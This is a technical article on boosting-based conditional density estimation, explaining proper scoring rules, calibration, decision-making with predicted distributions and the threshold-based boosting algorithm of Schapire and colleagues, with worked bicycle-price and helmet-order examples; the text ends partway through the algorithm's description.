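# Boosting-based conditional density estimation: predicting distributions instead of points

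## Conditional distributions, boosting and how forecasts are scored

Boosting-based conditional density estimation is a family of machine-learning methods that forecast a numerical outcome as a probability distribution over the values it might take, given the known facts of the case. Most regression methods instead return a single number for each case, called a point prediction. Boosting builds the forecast by adding up many small models, each of which corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left. The idea goes back to 2002, when Schapire, Stone, McAllester, Littman and Csirik published an algorithm of this kind.

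Duan, Avati and colleagues point out in *NGBoost* (2020) that most classifiers already give a probability for every class, and that boosted classifiers do so by default, while boosted regression gives only a single number.

### One price in three forms

Take a used bicycle that is about to go to auction. The features, written x, are what the forecaster knows beforehand, such as its age and make. The outcome y is the selling price in dollars. Suppose the forecast for this bicycle spreads its probability over four price ranges, evenly within each:

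| Price range | Probability | Density, per dollar | CDF at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.70 |
| 60 to 80 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| 80 to 100 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

This distribution is conditional because a bicycle with other features would have a different table. The conditional density $f(y\mid x)$ is the function whose area over an interval equals the probability that the price falls in that interval. The 0.025 in the table is a density, not a probability. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 20 dollars, gives the probability, 0.5.

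The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, written $F(y\mid x)$, is the probability that the price is at most y. A quantile runs the other way, from a probability to a price: the 0.9 quantile is the price that the outcome stays below with probability 0.9, here 80 dollars. The 0.1 quantile is 30 and the median, which is the 0.5 quantile, is 52. Each form follows from another:

$$F(y\mid x)=\int_{-\infty}^{y} f(t\mid x)\,dt,\qquad f(y\mid x)=\frac{dF(y\mid x)}{dy},\qquad Q(\alpha\mid x)=F^{-1}(\alpha\mid x).$$

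The density is the slope of the CDF, and the quantile function Q is the inverse of the CDF. If the CDF is 0.45 at a price of 50 and 0.80 at 70, the probability of a price between 50 and 70 is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35.

These conversions are exact only when the whole curve is available. A forecast of the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles fixes only three points of the CDF. Joining them with straight lines gives a density of about 0.018 from 30 to 52, where the table has 0.010 up to 40 and 0.025 above it. This flattens the peak, and the three points don't determine the shape of the tails.

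Forecasting systems differ in what they output, so Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) had to convert histograms, quantiles, samples and densities to a common form for *ScoringBench*, a public comparison of regression models. When a model had no histogram, they interpolated its CDF with a non-decreasing curve, divided the outcome axis into bins of equal width, and took the difference in the CDF between each bin's edges as that bin's probability. They describe this as in effect a smoothing scheme, so a density score for such a model partly reflects the interpolation.

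### Boosting, step by step

The small models in boosting, called base learners, are usually decision trees. A regression tree compares one feature with a threshold to send each case left or right, and may repeat this a few times. It then assigns the same number to every case in the same final group, or leaf. A tree with a single split is called a decision stump.

The general recipe, gradient boosting, comes from Friedman's *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). It needs a loss $L(y,F)$, a measure of how bad the prediction F is when the outcome is y, and it works for any loss with a derivative:

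1. Start from the constant prediction $F_0$ that has the lowest total loss on the training data.
2. For each training example, compute the negative gradient of the loss at the current prediction. This number gives the direction in which the prediction should move, and how steeply the loss falls that way.
3. Fit a small tree to these numbers by least squares, so that the tree can supply a correction for new cases too.
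4. Set each leaf to the value that lowers the loss most, and add a fraction of the tree to the predictions.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the loss on data held out from training no longer improves.

In symbols, round m computes

$$g_i=-\left.\frac{\partial L(y_i,F)}{\partial F}\right|_{F=F_{m-1}(x_i)},\qquad F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\nu\,h_m(x),$$

where $h_m$ is the new tree and ν, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With squared error, $L=(y-F)^2/2$, the negative gradient is simply $y-F$, the residual. Each tree then predicts what remains of the error, and the best value for a leaf is the mean residual of the cases in it.

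We can follow two rounds of boosting by hand with four past sales. Age in years is the only feature, and the trees are stumps. The learning rate is 0.5, which is larger than usual, so that changes in the predictions are easy to see.

| Bicycle | Age | Price | Start | Residual | After round 1 | Residual | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 95 | 65 | 30 | 80 | 15 | 85 |
| B | 2 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
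| C | 5 | 60 | 65 | −5 | 60 | 0 | 55 |
| D | 5 | 40 | 65 | −25 | 60 | −20 | 55 |

The initial prediction for every bicycle is the mean price, 65. In round 1, the stump that best fits the residuals separates bicycle A from the others. Its leaf values are the mean residuals, 30 and −10, and boosting adds half of each to the predictions. In round 2, the best split is between ages 2 and 5, with leaf values 10 and −10. The sum of squared residuals falls from 1,550 to 650 after round 1 and to 350 after round 2.

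The squared error can never fall below 200, because bicycles C and D have the same age and so always receive the same prediction. Their combined squared error is smallest at their average price, so with more rounds the prediction for a five-year-old bicycle approaches 50 dollars. Neither bicycle sold at that price, and the prediction doesn't show that their prices differed by 20 dollars. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) gives the general rule that the conditional mean minimises expected squared error and the conditional median minimises expected absolute error, whatever method is used to fit the model.

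One can read a squared-error model as forecasting a normal distribution around the predicted mean, with one fixed, unknown variance. Duan and colleagues find little use in this reading because the spread is the same for every case. A forecast that conveys both the size of the outcome and its uncertainty needs at least two numbers that vary with x.

The learning rate and the number of rounds depend on each other. Friedman simulated 5,000 training examples, boosted trees with 11 leaves, and measured the average absolute error relative to that of the best constant prediction. With a learning rate of 1, the error was lowest after 15 rounds, at 0.48. With 0.125 it was lowest after 146 rounds, at 0.32, and with 0.03 after 855 rounds, also at 0.32. Smaller steps reduced the error up to a point but took more computing time. Friedman could not explain why they helped so much. Shrinking the finished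 model by a constant factor did almost nothing, so the benefit has to come from how each small step changes the trees that follow.

Too many boosting rounds lead to overfitting, where the trees start to fit chance patterns in the training data and predictions for new cases get worse. Early stopping guards against this, and *Tree-based boosting with functional data* (2021) gives the standard definition, which is to choose the round with the lowest loss on a validation set. A common version in practice, used in *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (2024), stops training after ten rounds without improvement.

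The choice of which loss to monitor matters more for distributions than for plain predictions. In the two-class part of Friedman's simulation, at a learning rate of 1, the likelihood on fresh data was best after 20 rounds, but the classification error kept falling until round 436. The predicted class depends only on the sign of F, while the probability also depends on its size. Overfitting apparently damaged the size first, so the probabilities got worse while the classifications were still improving.

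### Scores for a whole distribution

Steps 1 to 5 don't require squared error as the loss, so a boosting method for distributions can keep the same steps and change the loss. The new loss has to compare a predicted distribution with a single observed number, because we never observe the true distribution of one bicycle's price.

Such a loss is a scoring rule. Write $S(P,y)$ for the penalty when the forecast is P and the outcome is y. The rule is proper if, whenever outcomes really come from a distribution Q, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than Q itself:

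$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,S(Q,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,S(P,Y)\quad\text{for all }P.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution Q minimizes the expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper scoring rules do for conditional distributions what squared error does for conditional means.

The condition rules out some natural scoring rules. Suppose a bicycle sells with probability 0.7, and a forecaster who states probability p for a sale earns p points if it sells and 1 − p if it does not. The expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by claiming certainty. If the reward is instead the logarithm of p or 1 − p, the expected reward is largest at p = 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring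 Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same defect for densities. When the score equals the density at the outcome, forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating the peaks of their forecasts.

**The log score** is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome:

$$S_{\log}(f,y)=-\log f(y\mid x).$$

It is also called negative log-likelihood (NLL). With natural logarithms, the forecast in the first table scores 3.69 if the bicycle sells for 55 and 5.30 if it sells for 90. If it sells for 110, where the forecast density is zero, the score is infinite, and a single such case makes any average infinite. The score also depends on the unit. Switching from dollars to cents divides every density by 100 and adds 4.6 to every score, so log scores are comparable only between forecasts of the same outcome in the same unit.

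Prices create another problem because they tend to be round numbers. When outcomes can take only certain values, a density forecast can improve its log score by placing very tall, thin spikes on exactly those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition. The log score also ignores distance, so probability placed one dollar from the outcome counts the same as probability placed fifty dollars away.

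**The continuous ranked probability score**, or CRPS, starts from the CDF. The outcome has a step function of its own, which is 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. The CRPS is the squared gap between the forecast CDF and this step, added up over all thresholds t:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t\mid x)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\big)^2dt=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

In the second form, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and the second offsets part of that distance, by more when the forecast is more spread out.

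Suppose another five-year-old bicycle sells for 60 dollars. A point forecast of 50 has a CDF that jumps from 0 to 1 at 50, so it differs from the outcome's step by 1 between 50 and 60, and the CRPS is 10. A forecast of equal chances for 40 and 60 has a CDF of 0.5 between those prices, so the squared gap is 0.25 over 20 dollars, and the CRPS is 5. The scores would be the same if the bicycle sold for 40. If it sold for exactly 50, the point forecast would score 0 and the two-price forecast 5, so the two-price forecast has the advantage only because such bicycles do sell near 40 or 60.

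For a point forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error, which makes it possible to compare single numbers and distributions on one scale, in dollars. It needs no density either. *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (2024) relies on both properties to score forecasts that put all their probability on separate values, as the two-price forecast does. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form. In the convention where lower is better, with $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and CDF, it is

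$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

A normal forecast with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 scores 6.0 on the sale at 60.

**The pinball loss** applies to one quantile at a time. For a forecast q of the quantile at level α,

$$\rho_\alpha(y-q)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At level 0.9, a forecast of 80 has a loss of 2 if the price turns out to be 60 and 18 if it turns out to be 100. An outcome above the forecast gives nine times the loss of one equally far below. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the forecast q is $F(q\mid x)-\alpha$, which is zero exactly where q is the α-quantile. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) credits the loss to Koenker and Bassett, who introduced it in 1978.

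The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss, integrated over all levels from 0 to 1. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a neural network for tabular data, uses this identity to compute the CRPS from quantiles. For the two-price forecast and a sale at 60, the levels above 0.5 contribute nothing, because the forecast quantile there is also 60. Below 0.5, the forecast quantile is 20 less than the sale price, so those levels contribute the integral of 2α · 20, which is 5, as before. A model that minimises the pinball loss at many evenly spaced levels therefore minimises an approximation of the CRPS.

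Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the perfect forecast the best expected score, but different rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data removes this disagreement.

### Calibration and sharpness

A score ranks forecasts but does not show what is wrong with them, so forecasters also examine calibration and sharpness separately. Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, outcomes given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) states the aim as the sharpest possible forecasts subject to calibration.

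The standard check of calibration evaluates each forecast CDF at the observed outcome. The result is called the probability integral transform (PIT) value. If the bicycle in the first table sells for 55, its PIT value is $u=F(55\mid x)=0.575$. For correct continuous forecasts, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many cases, because u is at most 0.3, for example, exactly when the outcome is at most the 0.3 quantile, which happens with probability 0.3.

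A histogram of the values can then show how the forecasts are miscalibrated. A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide, since outcomes rarely reach the edges. A U shape usually means that they are too narrow, and a slope means bias. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally enough. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) uses 1,000 and adds a chi-square test, which compares the count in each bin with the count expected in a flat histogram. Errors of neighbouring forecasts tend to be correlated, which breaks the assumptions of many formal tests. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) also warns that a strict test can penalise even slight miscalibration so heavily that models become hard to compare.

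Counts, such as units sold, need an adjustment because their CDF moves in jumps, so u cannot be uniform even for a perfect forecast. Drawing u at random between the CDF's value just below the observed count and its value at that count corrects for this.

Forecasts can pass the check without being ideal. Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation with 10,000 rounds. Each round draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the right distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2. The unfocused forecaster mixes the right distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1. Hamill's forecaster picks at random among three distributions that are too high, too low or too wide. All four produce essentially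 flat histograms.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Coverage does not separate them either, but interval width does, and so do both proper scores, which reflect calibration and sharpness together. The climatological forecaster matters for boosting because a boosted model is equivalent to it before the first tree, when it predicts the same distribution for every case. A model that has learned nothing from the features can therefore easily pass the uniformity check.

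### Noise in the outcome and limits of the data

A price can be hard to forecast for two reasons. The first is noise in the outcome, or aleatoric uncertainty. Bicycles C and D were both five years old but sold for 40 and 60, and a forecaster who knows only age could not remove that spread by training on more sales. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having few sales and shrinks as data accumulate. Two sales are little evidence of what five-year-old bicycles fetch in general. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which someone who knew the conditional distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty but still would not know the price.

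The division depends on the features. If the forecaster also recorded the state of the frame, that might explain why one bicycle sold for 20 dollars more than the other, and part of the noise would become learnable. But as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains, a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as the noise goes down.

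Most boosting methods for conditional distributions model only the noise. They estimate $f(y\mid x)$ without accounting for uncertainty in the estimate itself. For example, after two rounds, the small model above predicts 55 for both a five-year-old bicycle and a thirty-year-old one, because both fall in the same leaves. A boosted distribution would likewise give both bicycles the same spread, although the data include no sales of bicycles close to thirty years old. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several models with some randomness in each and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) describes this approach for boosted trees.

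## When a decision needs the distribution

People usually want a forecast because they have to make a decision, such as how much to order or whether to buy now or later. The mean is enough for some of these decisions, but for others the best action can be very different for two forecasts with the same mean.

### The expected-cost rule

Write $c(a,y)$ for the cost of taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y. The general rule is to take the action with the lowest expected cost under the conditional distribution:

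$$a^*(x)=\arg\min_a\,\mathbb{E}[c(a,Y)\mid x]=\arg\min_a\int c(a,y)\,f(y\mid x)\,dy.$$

The action that minimizes expected loss over the predicted distribution is called the Bayes act, the standard term used in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009). The best action for the most likely outcome can have a higher expected loss than one that does tolerably well across all outcomes.

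The rule assumes that the action does not affect the outcome. A shop that changes its price also changes its demand, so it needs a distribution of demand for each price it might set. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2014) treats this case separately because sales records show demand only at the prices the shop charged.

With squared-error cost the conditional mean μ is enough, as already noted, because the spread of outcomes adds the same amount to the expected cost of every action:

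$$\mathbb{E}[(a-Y)^2\mid x]=(a-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid x).$$

The mean is also enough when the cost is linear in the unknown quantity. Suppose a driver cares only about average travel time and can take a route that always lasts 50 minutes or one whose duration varies. The driver only needs to know whether the second route's mean duration is below 50 minutes. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on fitting models to the decisions they serve, gives the general form. If the decision is a list of quantities w and their unit costs C are uncertain, then $\mathbb{E}[C^\top w\mid x]=\mathbb{E}[C\mid x]^\top w$, so only the mean of C given x matters. Shortest-path, matching and ranking problems often have this form.

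### How much stock to order

Suppose a bicycle shop has to order helmets before the season starts. Each helmet it is short costs 9 dollars in lost profit, and each one left over costs 1 dollar. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many will sell. With b for the cost of a missing unit and h for the cost of a surplus one,

$$c(a,y)=b\,\max(y-a,0)+h\,\max(a-y,0).$$

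To find the best order, consider adding one more helmet to an order of a. With probability $F(a\mid x)$, demand is no higher than a, so the extra helmet stays on the shelf and costs h. With probability $1-F(a\mid x)$ it sells and saves b. Adding helmets pays until the two sides balance:

$$h\,F(a\mid x)=b\,\big(1-F(a\mid x)\big)\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(a^*\mid x)=\frac{b}{b+h}=\frac{9}{10}.$$

The shop should order the 0.9 quantile of demand. The shop's cost is ten times the pinball loss at level 0.9, so a model trained to minimize that loss is also trained to minimize the cost.

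For normal demand with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 0.9 quantile is μ + 1.28σ. The expected cost is about 3.99σ if the shop orders the mean and 1.75σ if it orders the 0.9 quantile. With a mean of 100 helmets:

| Standard deviation | Expected cost of ordering the mean | Best order | Expected cost of the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 113 | 18 |
| 40 | 160 | 151 | 70 |

Both rows have the same mean, so the shop can't tell from a point prediction of 100 which order to place. A fixed safety margin doesn't solve the problem either, because the right margin is 13 helmets in one case and 51 in the other.

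A better estimate of the mean would not help. Bertsimas and Kallus simulated a company that supplies twelve locations from five warehouses. It can produce goods cheaply in advance or at a higher price once demand is known. They first planned production as if the point predictions of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, were certain. As data accumulated, the cost soon stopped falling and stayed above the optimum. They then used the forest to find past cases similar to the new one and chose the plan with the lowest average cost across their outcomes. This method applies the expected-cost rule to a distribution made of past outcomes, and its cost approached the optimum.

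Bertsimas and Kallus also warn against using the error bar on the estimated mean in place of the spread of outcomes, because the error bar measures only epistemic uncertainty.

### Decisions that no single number serves

The 0.9 quantile is enough only if the costs are known when the model is trained and don't change later. With a standard deviation of 40, the best order falls from 151 to 127 if the shortage cost drops to 3, and rises to 166 if it increases to 19. In an inventory experiment in *Contextual Decision Making* (Hong, Huang and Li, 2026), each surplus unit cost 90 and each missing unit cost between 30 and 120, depending on the case, so the best order ranged from the 0.25 quantile to the 0.57 quantile. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that it is rarely clear which feature of a distribution a point forecaster should report.

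A simulation by Gneiting shows what can happen when nobody specifies this. The outcome is a volatile asset value, generated as the square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ², where σ² changes from day to day. An expert knows the true distribution each day and reports its mean, σ². Two other forecasters always predict 0.05 and 5, respectively. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant 0.05 had a lower mean absolute error than the expert, 0.96 against 0.97. The constant 5 had a lower mean relative error, which divides the error by the forecast, at 0.87 against the expert's 0.97.

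An expert who knows the error measure in advance can calculate the best number for it from the same distribution. The best number is 0.455σ² for absolute error and 2.366σ² for relative error, although the expert knows the same things about the asset in both cases. Using these numbers lowers the scores to 0.86 and 0.75, respectively.

Several departments may also need the same forecast for different decisions. Hong and colleagues describe a data team that supplies demand scenarios, and each operations team applies its own costs and constraints to them. Even a single decision can require more than a point forecast if it involves several products. Liu describes multi-product ordering problems for which no single set of demand figures, treated as certain, leads to the best order.

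Some costs depend on whether the outcome crosses a threshold. Suppose a town can put up flood barriers for 50,000 dollars, and without them it suffers a million dollars of damage if the river rises above 160 centimetres. It should put them up when the probability of this exceeds 50,000/1,000,000, or 5%. If the forecast is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 40, the probability is 6.7% and the barriers are worth the money. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 10, the probability is about one in a billion.

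Banks and insurers often want the average loss in the worst tenth of cases, which they call the conditional value-at-risk. For a normal loss with mean 100 and standard deviation 40, it is 170, while the 0.9 quantile is only 151. Gneiting proved that no loss function has this tail average as its best single-number forecast. A model therefore can't learn it alone by minimizing a loss function, as it can a mean or a quantile, and there is no average score for ranking forecasts of it. Given the whole distribution, we can compute it by averaging all quantiles above level 0.9.

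A distribution with two peaks can make the mean useless. Suppose a dealer earns a bonus for guessing the price of a five-year-old bicycle to within 5 dollars, and the earlier forecast gives equal chances of 40 and 60 dollars. A guess of 50, the mean, never earns the bonus, while 40 and 60 each earn it half the time. Gneiting's rule for such all-or-nothing rewards is to choose the midpoint of the interval of the allowed width that contains the most probability. Landsgesell and colleagues add that a symmetric interval around the mean may cover a range where no outcomes occur. A single number can still be enough when a distribution has two peaks. For a shop with fixed costs, for example, the 0.9 quantile is the right order whatever the shape of the distribution.

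### The value of waiting

Sometimes the decision-maker can wait for more information before acting. The most that waiting can be worth is the difference between the expected cost of the best action now and the expected cost of acting after seeing the outcome:

$$V(x)=\min_a\mathbb{E}[c(a,Y)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_a c(a,Y)\,\Big|\,x\Big]\;\ge 0.$$

If the driver's uncertain route is equally likely to take 40 or 60 minutes, its mean is 50, the same as the fixed route, so a driver who has to choose now can take either. A driver who can check the traffic first takes the uncertain route when it lasts 40 minutes and the fixed one otherwise, for an average of 45, so the check is worth up to 5 minutes. If the uncertain route took 20 or 80 minutes instead, the check would be worth up to 15. The cost function is still linear and the mean is enough for choosing immediately, but the value of waiting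 depends on the spread. Liu derives the same inequality for problems in which part of the decision comes after the uncertain costs are known.

Knowing demand exactly would eliminate the shop's expected cost, so waiting is worth at most 70 dollars at a standard deviation of 40 and 18 dollars at a standard deviation of 10. If early sales would cut the standard deviation from 40 to 10, waiting for them would save a little over 50 dollars, and the shop should wait if ordering late adds less than that to its costs. The shop also has to estimate how much early sales will narrow the forecast, which it cannot get from the distribution of demand alone. If it treated a point prediction as certain, it would always put the value of waiting at zero. Schapire and colleagues developed their 2002 algorithm for a trading agent that faced choices of this kind in simulated travel auctions.

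### When the distribution is wrong

All these gains assume that the forecast distribution is about right. A badly miscalibrated distribution can do more harm than ignoring the spread. If the forecast gives a standard deviation of 10 when the true value is 40, the shop orders 113 helmets and its expected cost is 116, well above the optimum of 70 but still below the 160 it would pay by ordering the mean. If the forecast gives 40 when the true value is 10, the shop orders 151 helmets and its expected cost is 51, which is more than the 40 it would pay by ordering the mean.

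One response is end-to-end training, also called decision-focused learning or integrated estimation-optimization, which fits the model's parameters to minimise what the resulting actions would have cost on past data. The older approach, estimate-then-optimize, first fits a distribution by minimising the log score and then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under it.

Suppose the shop's model can adjust the mean of demand but assumes a standard deviation of 10 when it is actually 40. Estimating first gives the correct mean, 100, and an order of 113. End-to-end training raises the fitted mean to about 138, because that makes the 0.9 quantile 151, which is the correct order. The fitted model now has the wrong mean as well as the wrong standard deviation. If the shortage cost later fell to 1, the same as the surplus cost, a shop using this model would order 138 helmets when the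 best order is 100.

End-to-end training can help even when the decision needs only the mean. Liu gives an example with two routes, where the cost of one depends on a feature x and the best choice changes at about x = 1. A straight line fitted by least squares matches the data closely but puts the change at x = 4. A line that fits worse overall puts the change in the right place and so leads to better decisions.

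### What the comparisons found

Whether end-to-end training is better depends mainly on how wrong the model is. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares end-to-end training with estimating first by their regret, the expected cost above that of the best possible action. It proves that if the model family contains the true distribution and data are plentiful, estimating first is better, in that its regret is less likely to exceed any given level. This is because maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the log score, then gives the most precise estimates the data allow. If the family does not contain the true distribution, end-to-end training does at least as well given enough data.

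They also tested this on orders for five products, using models whose assumed spreads ranged from correct to badly wrong. Estimating first had the lowest regret when the spreads were right or nearly right. As the errors grew, the ranking gradually reversed, and more data no longer reduced the regret of either approach.

Every real model is somewhat wrong, so later work examined how large the error must be before end-to-end training does better than estimating first. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, found that estimating first can still be better at avoiding very large regrets when the model is nearly right. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compared the model's error with the sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n observations.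 Estimating first does better when the model's error is much smaller than the noise, and end-to-end training does better when it is much larger. When the two are similar, estimating first has more bias and less variance, and either method can do better. More data therefore favours end-to-end training if the model's error stays the same.

These results concern models with a fixed, limited set of parameters. Boosting can keep adding trees, which should reduce the bias but also makes the estimates noisier. We therefore can't tell from these results which approach is better for boosted models.

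The two approaches are also closely related, because the cost of the action that a forecast recommends is a proper scoring rule. If Q is the true distribution, no action has a lower expected cost than the one that is best under Q. The rule is not strictly proper, however. For the shop, for example, all forecasts with the same 0.9 quantile get the same score. An intermediate option is to train the whole distribution with a score that gives extra weight to the part that matters for the decision. Landsgesell and colleagues include a CRPS weighted in this way in *ScoringBench*, and they recommend matching the score to the application, especially when errors in one direction cost much more than errors in the other.

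### The price in data and computing

Estimating a distribution can take more data than estimating one number. In the warehouse simulation, with fewer than about 64 past observations, the best approach was to ignore the features and plan for the overall distribution of demand. But a distribution is not always harder to learn than the expected cost. Hong and colleagues derived upper bounds on the regret of two methods, one that learns the expected cost of each action directly and one that learns the distribution. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the error from using a limited number of scenarios, the bounds shrink with n as

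$$n^{-\beta_h/(2\beta_h+d_x)}\quad\text{and}\quad n^{-\beta_F/(2\beta_F+d_x+d_y)},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of features and $d_y$ the number of outcomes. The numbers $\beta_h$ and $\beta_F$ measure how smooth the expected cost and the conditional density are. Learning the distribution adds $d_y$ to the denominator, but greater smoothness can make up for it. With three features and one outcome, the exponents are −0.20 for an expected cost of smoothness 1 and −0.25 for a density of smoothness 2, so here the bound for the distribution shrinks faster.

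Their inventory experiment shows such a case. They made the shortage penalty jump as the features changed, while the distribution of demand varied smoothly. They compared a neural network that generates demand scenarios with the best of four methods that weight the costs of past cases. With 2,000 training cases, the best cost-based method did better in four of seven settings with different numbers of features. With 30,000 cases, the scenarios did better in all seven. At 100 features, they removed 87% of the avoidable cost, compared with 66% for the best cost-based method, or 71% when that method used the known penalty. The jumps in the penalty put the cost-based methods at a disadvantage, although taking the best of the four in each setting favoured them.

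Decisions based on scenarios took longer to compute. With 10,000 training cases, each took between 0.8 and 2.8 seconds, compared with at most 0.04 seconds for the cost-based methods. When Hong and colleagues planned stock for 15 stores that could transfer goods among themselves, a scenario-based decision took about three minutes. The fastest cost-based methods took about four seconds but produced worse decisions.

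End-to-end training takes extra computation. According to *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), a common version has to solve the optimization problem and differentiate through the solution at every update of the model. The helmet order needs neither step, because a model that outputs the conditional CDF or its quantiles gives the best order directly, at whatever quantile level the current costs require.

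## Boosting the probability of exceeding each threshold

Estimating the CDF at a single threshold is a classification problem, such as predicting whether a bicycle will sell for at least 50 dollars. Boosted classifiers already give probabilities for such yes-or-no outcomes, so a forecaster can build a whole distribution by using boosting to estimate the probability at many thresholds and joining the results.

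Schapire, Stone and colleagues (2002) used this method in *Modeling Auction Price Uncertainty Using Boosting-based Conditional Density Estimation* because their bidding program had to draw random samples of hotel prices. The same five researchers described the algorithm again in a longer 2003 article, *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (Stone, Schapire and colleagues).

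### From one number to many yes-or-no labels

The training data are m pairs $(x_i,y_i)$. The algorithm starts by cutting the range of the outcome into bins,

$$[b_0,b_1),\;[b_1,b_2),\;\dots,\;[b_k,b_{k+1}],$$

where $b_0$ and $b_{k+1}$ are the smallest and largest outcomes in the training data. The k breakpoints in between divide the training outcomes into groups of roughly equal size. Schapire and colleagues used k = 50, which gives 51 bins with about 2% of the outcomes in each. The bins are narrow where outcomes are common and wide where they are rare.

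It is often impossible to put exactly the same number of training outcomes in each bin, for example when many prices are the same round number. The algorithm therefore chooses the breakpoints that minimize $\sum_{j=0}^{k} q_j\ln q_j$, where $q_j$ is the fraction of training outcomes in bin j. This sum is lowest when all the fractions are equal. Dynamic programming finds the best breakpoints without trying every combination.

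For each inner breakpoint, the model has a score $f(x,j)$, which the logistic function Λ turns into the probability that the outcome is at least $b_j$:

$$p_j(x)=\Pr(y\ge b_j\mid x)=\Lambda\big(f(x,j)\big),\qquad \Lambda(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a score of 1 means 0.73. For a continuous outcome, $p_j$ is one minus the CDF at $b_j$.

Each past sale supplies a label for every breakpoint. A bicycle that sold for 65 dollars reached the breakpoints at 50 and 60, but not the one at 80. The label $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example i reached breakpoint j and −1 if it did not.

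The loss for one example and one breakpoint is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct side. The total loss adds this up over all examples and breakpoints:

$$-\sum_{i,j}\ln\Lambda\big(s_{ij}\,f(x_i,j)\big),\qquad\text{where } -\ln\Lambda(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z}).$$

Each term is a log score for a yes-or-no event, so the sum is a proper score for the probabilities at the breakpoints. It resembles the CRPS, but uses a logarithm instead of a squared difference and has more thresholds where outcomes are common. Unlike the log score of a density, it doesn't depend directly on how much probability the forecast gives to the bin containing the outcome.

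### One round of boosting

Let $f_t$ be the sum of the base learners added before round t, starting from zero. The algorithm gives each example-breakpoint pair the weight

$$W_{ij}=\Lambda\big(-s_{ij}\,f_t(x_i,j)\big),$$

which is the probability that the current model puts on the wrong side of the breakpoint. All weights start at 0.5. A pair's weight approaches 0 as the model becomes confidently right about it and 1 as the model becomes confidently wrong. The algorithm then adds the function $h_t$ that minimizes

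$$\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,e^{-s_{ij}h_t(x_i,j)}.$$

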